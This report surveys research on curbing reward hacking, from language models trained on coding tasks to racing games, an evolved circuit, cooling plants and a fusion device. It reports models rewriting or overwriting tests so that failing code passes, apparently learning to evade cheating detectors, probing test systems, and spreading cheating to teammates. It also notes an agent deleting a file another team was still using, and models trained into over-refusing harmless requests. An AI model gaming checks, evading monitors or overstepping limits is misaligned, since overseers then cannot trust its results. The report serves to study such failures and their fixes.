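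*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does not use a trusted policy, because staying close to one often lowers performance. When an agent has an experience with an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

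The estimate has to start from experience that contains no exploits. The robots got this experience by moving at random, because the exploits were hard to trigger by accident. In the gridworlds, agents exploring at random found the exploits quickly, so Opryshko and colleagues first trained them in copies of the environments with the exploits removed.

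## Penalties for detected cheating in language-model training

Developers now teach language models many skills through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for solving the problem, and a model that can alter the tests can pass them without solving it.

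Locking the test files would fix the environment itself, and Wu and Tang (2026) concede in *From Rebound to Remedy* that this is generally simpler than the method they propose. They and other researchers deliberately leave the tests unlocked to study what happens when a developer can only detect cheating and penalize it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one cheat earns 3 points while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0. The average is 0.375, so the cheat is 2.625 points above it and becomes more likely. A 3-point penalty would reduce the cheat's reward to 0, the same as the failed attempts.

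### How detector errors change the incentive

Penalizing detected cheating is another use of the fixed-weight penalty, with the detector's flag as the cost function. The boat-race game counted collisions exactly, but a detector misses some cheats and flags some honest answers. Both errors make cheating more rewarding relative to answering honestly.

Suppose passing the tests earns 3 points and a flag costs P points. The detector flags a share h of cheats and a share f of honest answers. If a cheat always passes the tests and an honest attempt passes with probability q, the expected rewards are

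cheating: 3 − hP

honest attempt: 3q − fP

Cheating therefore pays better whenever

q < 1 − (h − f)P/3

The table applies this to a penalty of 3 points. Its last column gives the penalty above which the model gains nothing by cheating, even on a problem it can't solve.

| Detector | Cheats flagged | Honest answers flagged | Cheating pays if honest success is below | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
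| No errors | 100% | 0% | Never | 3 |
| Some missed cheats | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3.33 |
| 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | 3.75 |
| 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% | 7.5 |

An imperfect detector first fails to deter cheating on the hardest problems, where honest attempts earn the least reward. A heavier penalty can make up for the detector's errors as long as the detector flags cheats more often than honest answers. But a heavier penalty also takes more reward away from each honest answer flagged by mistake. If these false alarms are random, a correct answer still earns 3 points more than a wrong one on average, but the reward signal is noisier. If they fall on a particular style of honest answer, training discourages that style.

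In an experiment without penalties, Wu and Tang showed how much honest success affects whether a model cheats. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the tests for programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. Both models first rewrote the tests, but their own code still failed the rewritten versions. They then turned to solving the problems, and after about 25 training steps went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, returned to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating.

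### Penalties compared with screening

A developer can also discard flagged answers from training, which is called screening. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared screening with penalties in an open benchmark. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode problems, with 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The model could overwrite the function that ran the tests by defining its own version, but nobody told it this. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 100 steps, and afterwards it cheated in 79 percent of its answers to new problems.

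With an error-free detector, a 3-point penalty kept cheating at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9 percent. Models trained either way solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Cheating rose under screening because the detector flagged only answers that failed the real tests. Correct answers that also overwrote the test function still counted, so training kept reinforcing the overwriting. The penalty made overwriting risky, because a model that did it lost points whenever its code was wrong.

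Wong and colleagues then tried less accurate detectors. They reversed some of the perfect detector's verdicts at random to simulate accuracies of 90 and 70 percent. They also built a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

Penalties still limited cheating better than screening did. Cheating rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Less accurate detectors reduced coding performance under both methods, and the reduction was larger with penalties. At equal detector accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher for screened models.

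The penalty run that failed used the 90 percent accurate detector, and it failed much as one would expect from the arithmetic. A few early cheats went undetected and raised the average reward for cheating above the overall average. Once a fifth of the answers were cheats, they earned 0.8 points on average, including the formatting reward, against 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. The 0.5 figure ignores false alarms, which would lower it to 0.2. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average for cheating to −0.1, though honest answers would have lost more points to false alarms.

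The results for the 70 percent accurate detector fit the arithmetic less well. Cheating should still have earned more reward on average than honest attempts on most problems, since the model initially solved only about 20 percent of them. Yet cheating stayed below 20 percent in every penalty run that used this detector. A likely reason is that average rewards matter only after a model has cheated many times. While cheats are rare, the outcome depends on whether the detector misses the first few, and three runs are too few to average out chance.

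Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to which errors a detector makes. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of cheats. Its penalty still protected against cheating, though it significantly reduced coding performance. The penalty from the probe, which was 80 percent accurate, eliminated cheating, while cheating averaged 15 percent with the simulated detector that was 90 percent accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to precursors of cheating. If so, some of its false alarms were useful. In the runs where cheating took over, detectors tended to become less accurate, which may mean that the model was learning to evade them, much as the Road Runner agent exploited its blocker's errors.

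Wu and Tang used the same judge in their experiments with less success. The penalty reduced cheating from 99.9 to 31.6 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 23.6 percent in Llama. Phi-4-mini then solved 8.1 percent of LeetCode problems honestly, up from 1.2 percent without the penalty but well below the 15.2 percent it reached when trained without write access. Wong and colleagues told their judge to look for overwritten test functions, among other tricks, whereas Wu and Tang asked only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator. The models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of naming the exploit.

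Wu and Tang got better results by penalizing a score z, computed from the model's internal activity, that tends to be high when it takes a shortcut. They compared two formulas for answers with above-average scores:

subtraction: r − 2z

multiplication: r × (1 − 2σ(z))

Here σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1, so multiplication turns a cheat's reward of 3.5 into a value between 0 and −3.5. Under subtraction, the same cheat still earns more than an honest failure worth 0.5 unless z is at least 1.5. Phi-4-mini cheated in 64.8 percent of cases after training with subtraction and in 24.9 percent after training with multiplication. Replacing the 2 in the multiplication formula with 1 left every flagged cheat with some positive reward, and the cheating rate was 84 percent.

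### Countdown-Code

The models in the experiments above found the loophole during reinforcement learning, whereas those in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had already seen examples of cheating. The environment is based on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can write a correct expression, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that anything passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. Training never directly uses the true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

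Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, and about 1.2 percent of these were cheats, which was enough to change how the models behaved later. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage. When the stage was included, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of those two, ended up cheating in 96 percent of its answers.

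Khalifa and colleagues tested several fixes on this model. Their penalty p, which was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 1 − p. A detected cheat still earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0. Honest work had a higher expected reward than a detected cheat only when its chance of success was above 1 − p, which is 25 percent with the largest penalty and 75 percent with the smallest. Cheating in this environment requires editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files could detect it without an answer key.

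All the penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger ones worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving. Telling the model not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster but made the model worse at the task itself. The true reward stabilized near 0.4 with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a stricter one.

The highest true reward, about 0.78, came from removing the cheats from the imitation data and then running the same reinforcement learning with no penalty. Cheating stayed near zero although the loophole was still open. The method requires checking the true reward of every example once, in advance. It also can't help with a model that discovers cheating by itself, as the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did when it learned to change the target in about 60 percent of its answers.

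The penalty applied only to tampering with files, but it also reduced other kinds of cheating on programming problems outside the game. The researchers measured what share of the answers that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for instance by listing the expected outputs instead of computing them. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCode problems. But the share on HumanEval had been 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalized model still cheated about five times as often as the original one.

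### Penalties discovered during training

In the coding experiments, the researchers knew which exploit to look for. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a system called Dynalize that searches for exploits while training is under way. It is for open-ended tasks, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences because no program can check the answer. The system repeats four steps:

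1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looking for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It describes any new habit as a penalty. At most one enters the list each time, after a check for duplicates.
3. A smaller model checks every answer against the list and deducts 0.5 points for each penalty that applies.
4. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

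Baldo and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps to reply as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. External benchmarks stood in for the true objective, scoring counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

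Dynalize raised the peak and reduced the later decline by more than half, even though its models scored lower on the reward model. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the result in Dynalize's favour. But two other judges scored the counselling conversations and found a similar or larger advantage.

Many of the exploits were harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread too, until a penalty explicitly covered it. At the end of training, the average counselling reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits with penalties and more than four without them. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones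 persisted at low rates.

The timing of the penalties shows repeated patching. In counselling, the system added 11 in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, so it was discovering new problems almost as quickly as before. Early penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, and later ones covered overuse of dashes and long lists of instructions. For stories, the system added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 4 in the next 100. It added a penalty for excessive story length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

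These counts probably overstate the number of separate exploits. A language model asked to look for faults tends to find some, and 5 of the 20 counselling penalties cover some form of unrequested explanation. Those five might cover new variants of a habit that was already penalized, or just describe the same habit again.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 new training pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair contained a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same prompt that did. When they trained a new counsellor on the corrected reward model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing.

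Running Dynalize with the corrected reward model produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. One was for curt sign-offs such as "Night.", which may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties targeted padding. But at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier ones, and one has the same title, "Stacked multi-part questions". Retraining therefore failed to remove some of the targeted habits and introduced new ones.

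The researchers acknowledge that Dynalize can't stop reward gaming before it starts, because it detects only what the model has already begun to do. A delay of several training steps matters little when the exploit is a repetitive opening, but it would matter more if a single occurrence could do serious harm. The researchers also tested Dynalize on one task at a time, and they expect that exploits could be more complex and harder to detect when a model trains on many tasks together.

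### A limit on gaming instead of a fixed price

Dynalize deducts 0.5 points for every habit, however common it is. A constrained method would set a limit on gaming instead. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in language models that had already learned to game a reward model.

The method first infers a reward function that explains how training changed the model's answers, and splits it into many small features. The features that contribute unusually heavily to the reward in known examples of gaming form a gaming part, G, and the rest form a clean part. The fixed-penalty version trains the model on the clean part minus a constant multiple of G. The constrained version maximizes the clean part while keeping the average of G below a limit ε, usually 10 to 20 percent of G's original level. It adjusts the penalty weight during training by the same rule as the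 Lagrangian methods for robots.

The table shows results from two of the researchers' tests. In one, they used a known reward function as the true objective so they could measure how far the proxy exceeded it. In the other, models had learned to refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution.

| Method | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.86 | 23.4% |
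| KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Clean part only | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on gaming | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit on gaming | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The fixed penalty and the limit did almost equally well, though the limit was slightly better in a third test, on needlessly long answers. As with other constrained methods, using a limit means choosing ε instead of tuning a penalty weight. Because the limit applies to the average, it still permits heavy gaming in a few answers.

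Most of the improvement came from identifying the gaming features. Simply leaving them out of the reward achieved more than 80 percent of the fixed penalty's gain on both measures. But Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of gaming to find those features, which they note limits the method against exploits nobody has anticipated.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

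Most of these experiments used small models and loopholes that researchers had left open. For the large models that companies now sell, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of independent tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, its front page listed these rates for four models released in November:

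| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

The range across all tested models is much wider. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates measure behaviour and can't show how much of the difference between models is due to penalties in training.

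Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 33 percent of attempts. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut this to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test, and four models cheated more often under instructions meant to stop them. Counts like these can also miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model that checks for cheating may overlook some instances.

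Tests of agents working alone may also understate how often they cheat in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

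## Systems whose environment could not be changed

Researchers in the coding experiments could have closed the loophole by locking a file. Designers don't have that option when their system runs on physical equipment or on software they don't control. This was the case for an evolved circuit, racing cars in a commercial game, cooling plants and a fusion device. Designers reported reward gaming in the circuit and the racing cars.

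### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that a computer designed by artificial evolution. This method isn't reinforcement learning, but it tests many designs, keeps those that score best and varies them, so the score, called fitness, serves as a reward. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). The circuits consisted of ten transistors joined by programmable switches, without the capacitor that normally sets the rate.

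Each design ran on real hardware and received the score

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency equals the target, and the ratio f_min / f_max is 1 only if the frequency stays constant. A circuit whose frequency was 60 Hz or lower scored only a. Layzell set that boundary so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply would not count as oscillation, so he had anticipated one kind of outside signal.

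The first term rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Layzell added it because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation produced nothing that evolution could improve.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1 percent of the target frequency and had an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a radio needs.

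The readings came 100 microseconds apart, so each test lasted about 2 milliseconds, during which a real oscillator completes 50 cycles. A radio signal that happened to stay steady for that long produced similar readings. The first term had also favoured amplifiers from the start.

### Which changes would have excluded the radio

Bird and Layzell do not report fixing the problem. They were interested in how new sensors evolve, and the radio was a welcome example. They could not have turned off every computer, because they needed one to run the evolution and set the switches. Metal shielding might have blocked the signals, but that would have been a change to the environment.

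Removing the reward for noise would not have excluded the radio, since the second term also rewards a signal picked up from outside if it is near the target frequency. It would also have brought back the original problem of getting evolution started. A minimum output of 100 millivolts, applied only once evolution was under way, would have ruled out the circuits that Bird and Layzell describe, but a radio with a stronger amplifier could still have passed.

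A longer test would have exposed the unsteady frequency, although a steady outside signal would still have passed. If a signal wandered between 10 and 25 kHz over one second, f_min / f_max would fall to 0.4 and the circuit would lose at least 60 percent of the maximum second term. But setting up a circuit and letting it settle took only about 6 milliseconds, so a one-second measurement would have made each test roughly 125 times as long.

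The most direct remedy would have been to test each circuit in several rooms and count only its worst score. A circuit that needed a particular nearby computer would then have failed, however strong or steady its signal, and so would some of the other circuits in the laboratory. A few stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits in earlier experiments worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

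Such a test could also reject real oscillators, because the output frequency changed by as much as 30 percent when Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones. He also could not have moved the search to a simulator without radio waves, because the evolved oscillators did not work in simulation, even when the simulation included the stray capacitance he expected in the hardware.

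### Walls and corners in Gran Turismo

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a finished PlayStation game known for its realistic driving. They had no direct access to the simulator and could not speed it up, pause it or see how it modelled the cars. Their program received data from four consoles, each running 20 cars, and sent driving commands back over a network.

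Lap times arrive too rarely to guide learning, so the agents earned reward for progress along the centre line of the track. Without a penalty for touching walls, they did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls. Fuchs and colleagues blame discounting, which makes an agent undervalue the time it will lose later by failing to brake. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used the same penalty with agents that saw images of the track, instead describes hitting walls as a more efficient way to save time. The two explanations differ on whether the agents were failing to drive fast laps or were driving fast in a way the designers didn't want.

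A fixed penalty for wall contact did not work. Depending on its size, the agents either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. Fuchs and colleagues replaced it with

penalty = c · v²

where v is the car's speed and c is a constant. This follows the physics of a crash, since a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

A car that goes twice as fast spends half as many time steps scraping the same stretch of wall, so a fixed penalty per step adds up to half as much per metre. Under the new formula, the faster car's penalty is four times as large per step and therefore twice as large per metre. The fixed penalty punished fast scraping less than slow scraping, which may be why no useful setting emerged.

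With the new penalty, agents beat the fastest recorded human lap in all three combinations of car and track. In one combination, which more than 50,000 people had tried, the margin was 0.15 seconds. The agents also learned to brake early, in one case about 100 metres before a hairpin bend. The fix worked on the training tracks, but an agent moved to an unfamiliar track got stuck in a hairpin.

Agents could also gain time by cutting corners. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, gave their agent, GT Sophy, no progress reward while it was off the course. They also applied a penalty proportional to its time off the course multiplied by the square of its speed. On the Sarthe track, where cars exceed 300 km/h, squaring the speed would have produced enormous penalties, so the team used the unsquared speed there and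 doubled the penalty in two difficult sequences of bends.

In a test on another track, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps that stayed within bounds from 98 to 90 percent. It also made the agent slower, with an average lap of 115.07 seconds instead of 114.47. The penalty therefore did not slow the agent down, perhaps because driving off the course already earned no progress reward. The penalty did not eliminate off-course driving, since both GT Sophy and its human opponents received several small penalties for it in a later match.

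The reward had another gap when GT Sophy raced against others. If an opponent was fast enough, GT Sophy learned to follow it and collect progress reward rather than risk a collision by overtaking. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for falling back. Without the penalty, an agent could have earned points by repeatedly dropping behind and passing again, much as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

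### Collisions and the problem of fault

Collisions were harder to penalize because the game recorded contact between cars but not who was to blame. In serious races, human judges called stewards assign blame based on the context. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to turn their judgements into a penalty.

| Collision penalty | Behaviour |
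|---|---|
| Any contact, in early agents | Sometimes braked or gave way too readily |
| Any contact, with a very large penalty | Pulled over, let the others pass and drove alone |
| Only contact that a written rule blamed on the agent | Found ways to hit opponents without a penalty |
| A small penalty for any contact, plus more for serious cases | Raced competitively, with some penalties from stewards |

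The team first considered training a classifier to assign blame for collisions but had too few labelled examples. It then tried several hand-written rules, but every version left loopholes. About a week before a public match in July 2021, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that test drivers expected stewards to disqualify the agents.

In the final design, GT Sophy lost a small amount of reward for any contact, whoever was at fault. It lost more for hitting a car from behind, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed. On Sarthe, it also received an extra penalty for contact it had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

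An agent can exploit a precise rule about blame wherever the rule differs from the stewards' judgement. Penalizing all contact removes that opportunity, but it also penalizes an agent when another driver hits it. Keeping the penalty small limited how much it disrupted normal racing.

In the July match, the agents received two collision penalties and one warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. GT Sophy lost 86 points to 70. In the October rematch it won 104 to 52, and on Sarthe it again received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Wurman and colleagues also trained versions without some of the collision penalties. These agents were notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

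The penalties were only part of the fix. Early agents became timid when penalized for any contact, but later ones did not, which Sony AI attributes to better driving skills and better training opponents. The usable size of a penalty can therefore change as an agent improves. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. The team couldn't rewrite the game, but it could change the training environment by choosing the agents' opponents.

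People also selected the agents that would race. Because behaviour still varied between saved versions, a committee reviewed test results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The October result therefore reflects human screening as well as the reward function.

### Cooling two buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on working equipment. It controlled the plant that chills water for air conditioning, first on a university campus and then in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator and couldn't change the weather or how many people needed cooling. The agent's reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step. This reward alone would favour turning the cooling off, so the constraints had to cover comfort and safe operation.

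Engineers and building managers wrote 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on later sensor readings. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints.
2. Several neural networks, trained on data from the plant, predict the energy use and sensor readings for each combination.
3. The agent discards combinations whose predicted readings, plus a safety margin, exceed a limit. The margin is larger when the networks disagree.
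4. It usually chooses the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, after allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tries another to learn more.

Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 7 °C, the networks predict an average of 6.5 °C for a given setting, and the margin is one standard deviation of their predictions. The agent can use the setting if the standard deviation is 0.3 °C, but not if it is 0.8 °C. This method resembles a safety layer, except that the agent discards unsuitable actions instead of adjusting them.

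Luo and colleagues chose this method partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who knew the plant. Small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable, but nobody could easily say how much energy a violation had to save to be justified. The researchers also couldn't guarantee that the agent would stay within those limits, since it relied on learned predictions.

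The main problem Luo and colleagues report is that the agent was constrained too tightly. Managers could recognize a bad situation but had never had to write down all their rules in advance. Some rules conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. At other times, the agent wasn't allowed to take useful actions that the existing controller took. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, the building-management company, to relax the constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the existing controller took over whenever the agent had no safe action, so the cooling did not stop.

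The researchers also took some decisions away from the agent. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run, because switching one off could affect the plant for two hours and the agent predicted only 15 minutes ahead. They excluded the order in which chillers started, because its effects had to balance over several weeks.

For three months at each site, the agent and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days. The agent used about 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building, and met the sensor limits about as often as the existing controller did. It saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers needed less power. This saving was real because the reward counted the energy used by the whole plant.

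Luo and colleagues describe no reward gaming among the problems they encountered. That is encouraging, but they did not test whether the agent would have gamed the reward without its constraints. Short predictions, a large set of expert rules and a fallback controller all restricted what it could do. Evidence from longer industrial use is also scarce. The 2026 survey still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two trials, and notes that they were field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment.

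### Training in a simulator for a machine that can't be edited

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled 19 magnetic coils in a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. The agent sent new commands 10,000 times a second. Nobody could change the physics of the real device, but the agent did all its learning in a simulator and then ran on the device without further training.

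An agent trained in a simulator may game its reward with a strategy that works only because the simulated physics is wrong. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator was inaccurate under some conditions, so they ended the simulated run and penalized the agent when it reached those conditions. They used the same method to enforce equipment limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. They also varied properties such as plasma pressure during training, so that the agent would not depend on one exact set of conditions.

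In a basic test on the real tokamak, the agent kept the plasma's current within about 0.5 percent of its target and its outline within 0.75 centimetres, on average. It also produced several more complicated plasma shapes. Degrave and colleagues report no reward gaming in these experiments. The penalties were a precaution, and the successful transfer alone doesn't show what the agent would have learned without them.

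If an exploit exists only in a simulator, designers can correct the faulty physics and train again without risk to the machine. But if the exploit also works on the real machine, removing it from the simulator only prevents the agent from learning it during that training, and an agent that continued to learn after deployment could still discover it. Designers may also never see an exploit that depends on something the simulator omits, as the radio depended on signals from other equipment.

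### Why repairs take longer outside a simulator

On a live system, an agent has far less data for finding exploits than in simulation, and its designers have far less data for correcting them. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties of such systems. There is often only one copy of the system, it can't run faster than real time, and the agent has to perform acceptably while it learns.

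The cooling plant produced one sample every five minutes, or 288 a day. The four consoles in the first Gran Turismo experiment ran 80 cars, each receiving ten commands a second, so they produced as much data in 0.36 seconds as the plant did in a day. Even so, training GT Sophy to race in traffic took between 7 and 12 days, so testing a revised penalty was much slower than in an ordinary simulator.

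When data arrives slowly, an agent has fewer chances to discover an exploit, which may partly explain why the cooling trials reported none. Designers also have fewer chances to test a correction when an exploit does appear. In the cooling trials, changing weather made short comparisons unreliable, and Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their changes had helped. If every penalty setting needed a three-month trial, testing the 343 combinations that Roy and colleagues tried on their video-game character would take more than 85 years at one site.

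Incomplete measurements make exploits harder to notice. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that designers usually can't observe wear on a motor or the build-up of material in a pipe. In the cooling plants, temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. A change in a reading could therefore reflect the agent's behaviour, the equipment or the sensor. Human supervision doesn't always make up for missing measurements. The cases Dharna and colleagues collected in 2026 include algorithms that bypassed human oversight on physical manipulation tasks.

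Some effects also appear too late to guide the agent or warn its designers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, where it may take weeks to learn whether a user valued an item. If a cooling agent saved energy by running one machine too hard, the savings would appear within minutes and the damage perhaps months later. A prediction covering the next 15 minutes would miss that damage, and a penalty for the damage would arrive long after the agent had learned to overwork the machine.

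Designers may not have stated the safety constraints. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, operators often take these constraints for granted, and records of normal operation contain few violations to learn them from. When an agent optimizes one measure, its designers discover others that they need to protect. The paper therefore recommends reporting each part of the reward and each kind of violation separately, so that a good total doesn't hide a worse result in one of them. On a live system, each newly discovered measure requires another round of data collection while the agent continues to operate.

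## How often the repairs failed

The studies can't be combined into a general failure rate for penalties and constraints because they measured different things. Saunders and colleagues counted deaths per frame of a video game, Ji and colleagues counted tasks within a cost limit, and Wu and Tang counted answers that involved cheating. The number of failures also depends on whether agents or studies are counted. Roy and colleagues trained 343 agents with fixed penalties for three requirements, and none succeeded, which could count as 343 failures or one.

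Researchers also differ in which results they publish. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at its best penalty weight, while Weights & Biases covered a sweep of weights, most of which worked badly. Reporting the best weight would make the same penalty seem far more reliable than reporting the sweep would.

### Outcomes by type of repair

The table sorts 23 of the studies described so far by the outcomes they observed. A study can have several outcomes because most tested more than one version of a repair. "Partly" means the researchers measured success at the task, compared the agent with an expert or watched what it did, but had no full score for the true objective. The table omits hide-and-seek, where the designers added walls and a penalty together, and the cooling plants, where no agent ran without its constraints.

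| Repair | Study | True objective measured separately | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change | Whidden | Partly | Corrected |
| Fixed penalty | Wainwright and Eckersley | Yes | Kept violating, gave up, new exploit |
| Fixed penalty | Fuchs and colleagues | Yes | Corrected, kept violating, gave up |
| Fixed penalty | Wurman and colleagues | Yes | Kept violating, gave up, new exploit |
| Fixed penalty | Osei | Yes | Corrected, kept violating |
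| Cost limit | Achiam and colleagues | No | Corrected, kept violating, gave up |
| Cost limit | Ray and colleagues | No | Kept violating, gave up |
| Cost limit | Ji and colleagues | No | Corrected, kept violating |
| Cost limit | Yang and colleagues | Partly | Corrected, kept violating, gave up |
| Cost limit | Roy and colleagues | Partly | Corrected, gave up |
| Learned constraint | Anwar and colleagues | Partly | Corrected |
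| Shield | Alshiekh and colleagues | No | Corrected |
| Safety layer | Dalal and colleagues | No | Corrected, kept violating |
| Filter with penalty | Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | No | Corrected, kept violating |
| Learned blocker | Saunders and colleagues | Yes | Corrected, kept violating, new exploit |
| Side-effect penalty | Krakovna and colleagues | Yes | Corrected, new exploit |
| Side-effect penalty | Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Kept violating, gave up |
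| Distance penalty | Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes | Corrected |
| Cheating penalty | Wong and colleagues | Yes | Corrected, kept violating |
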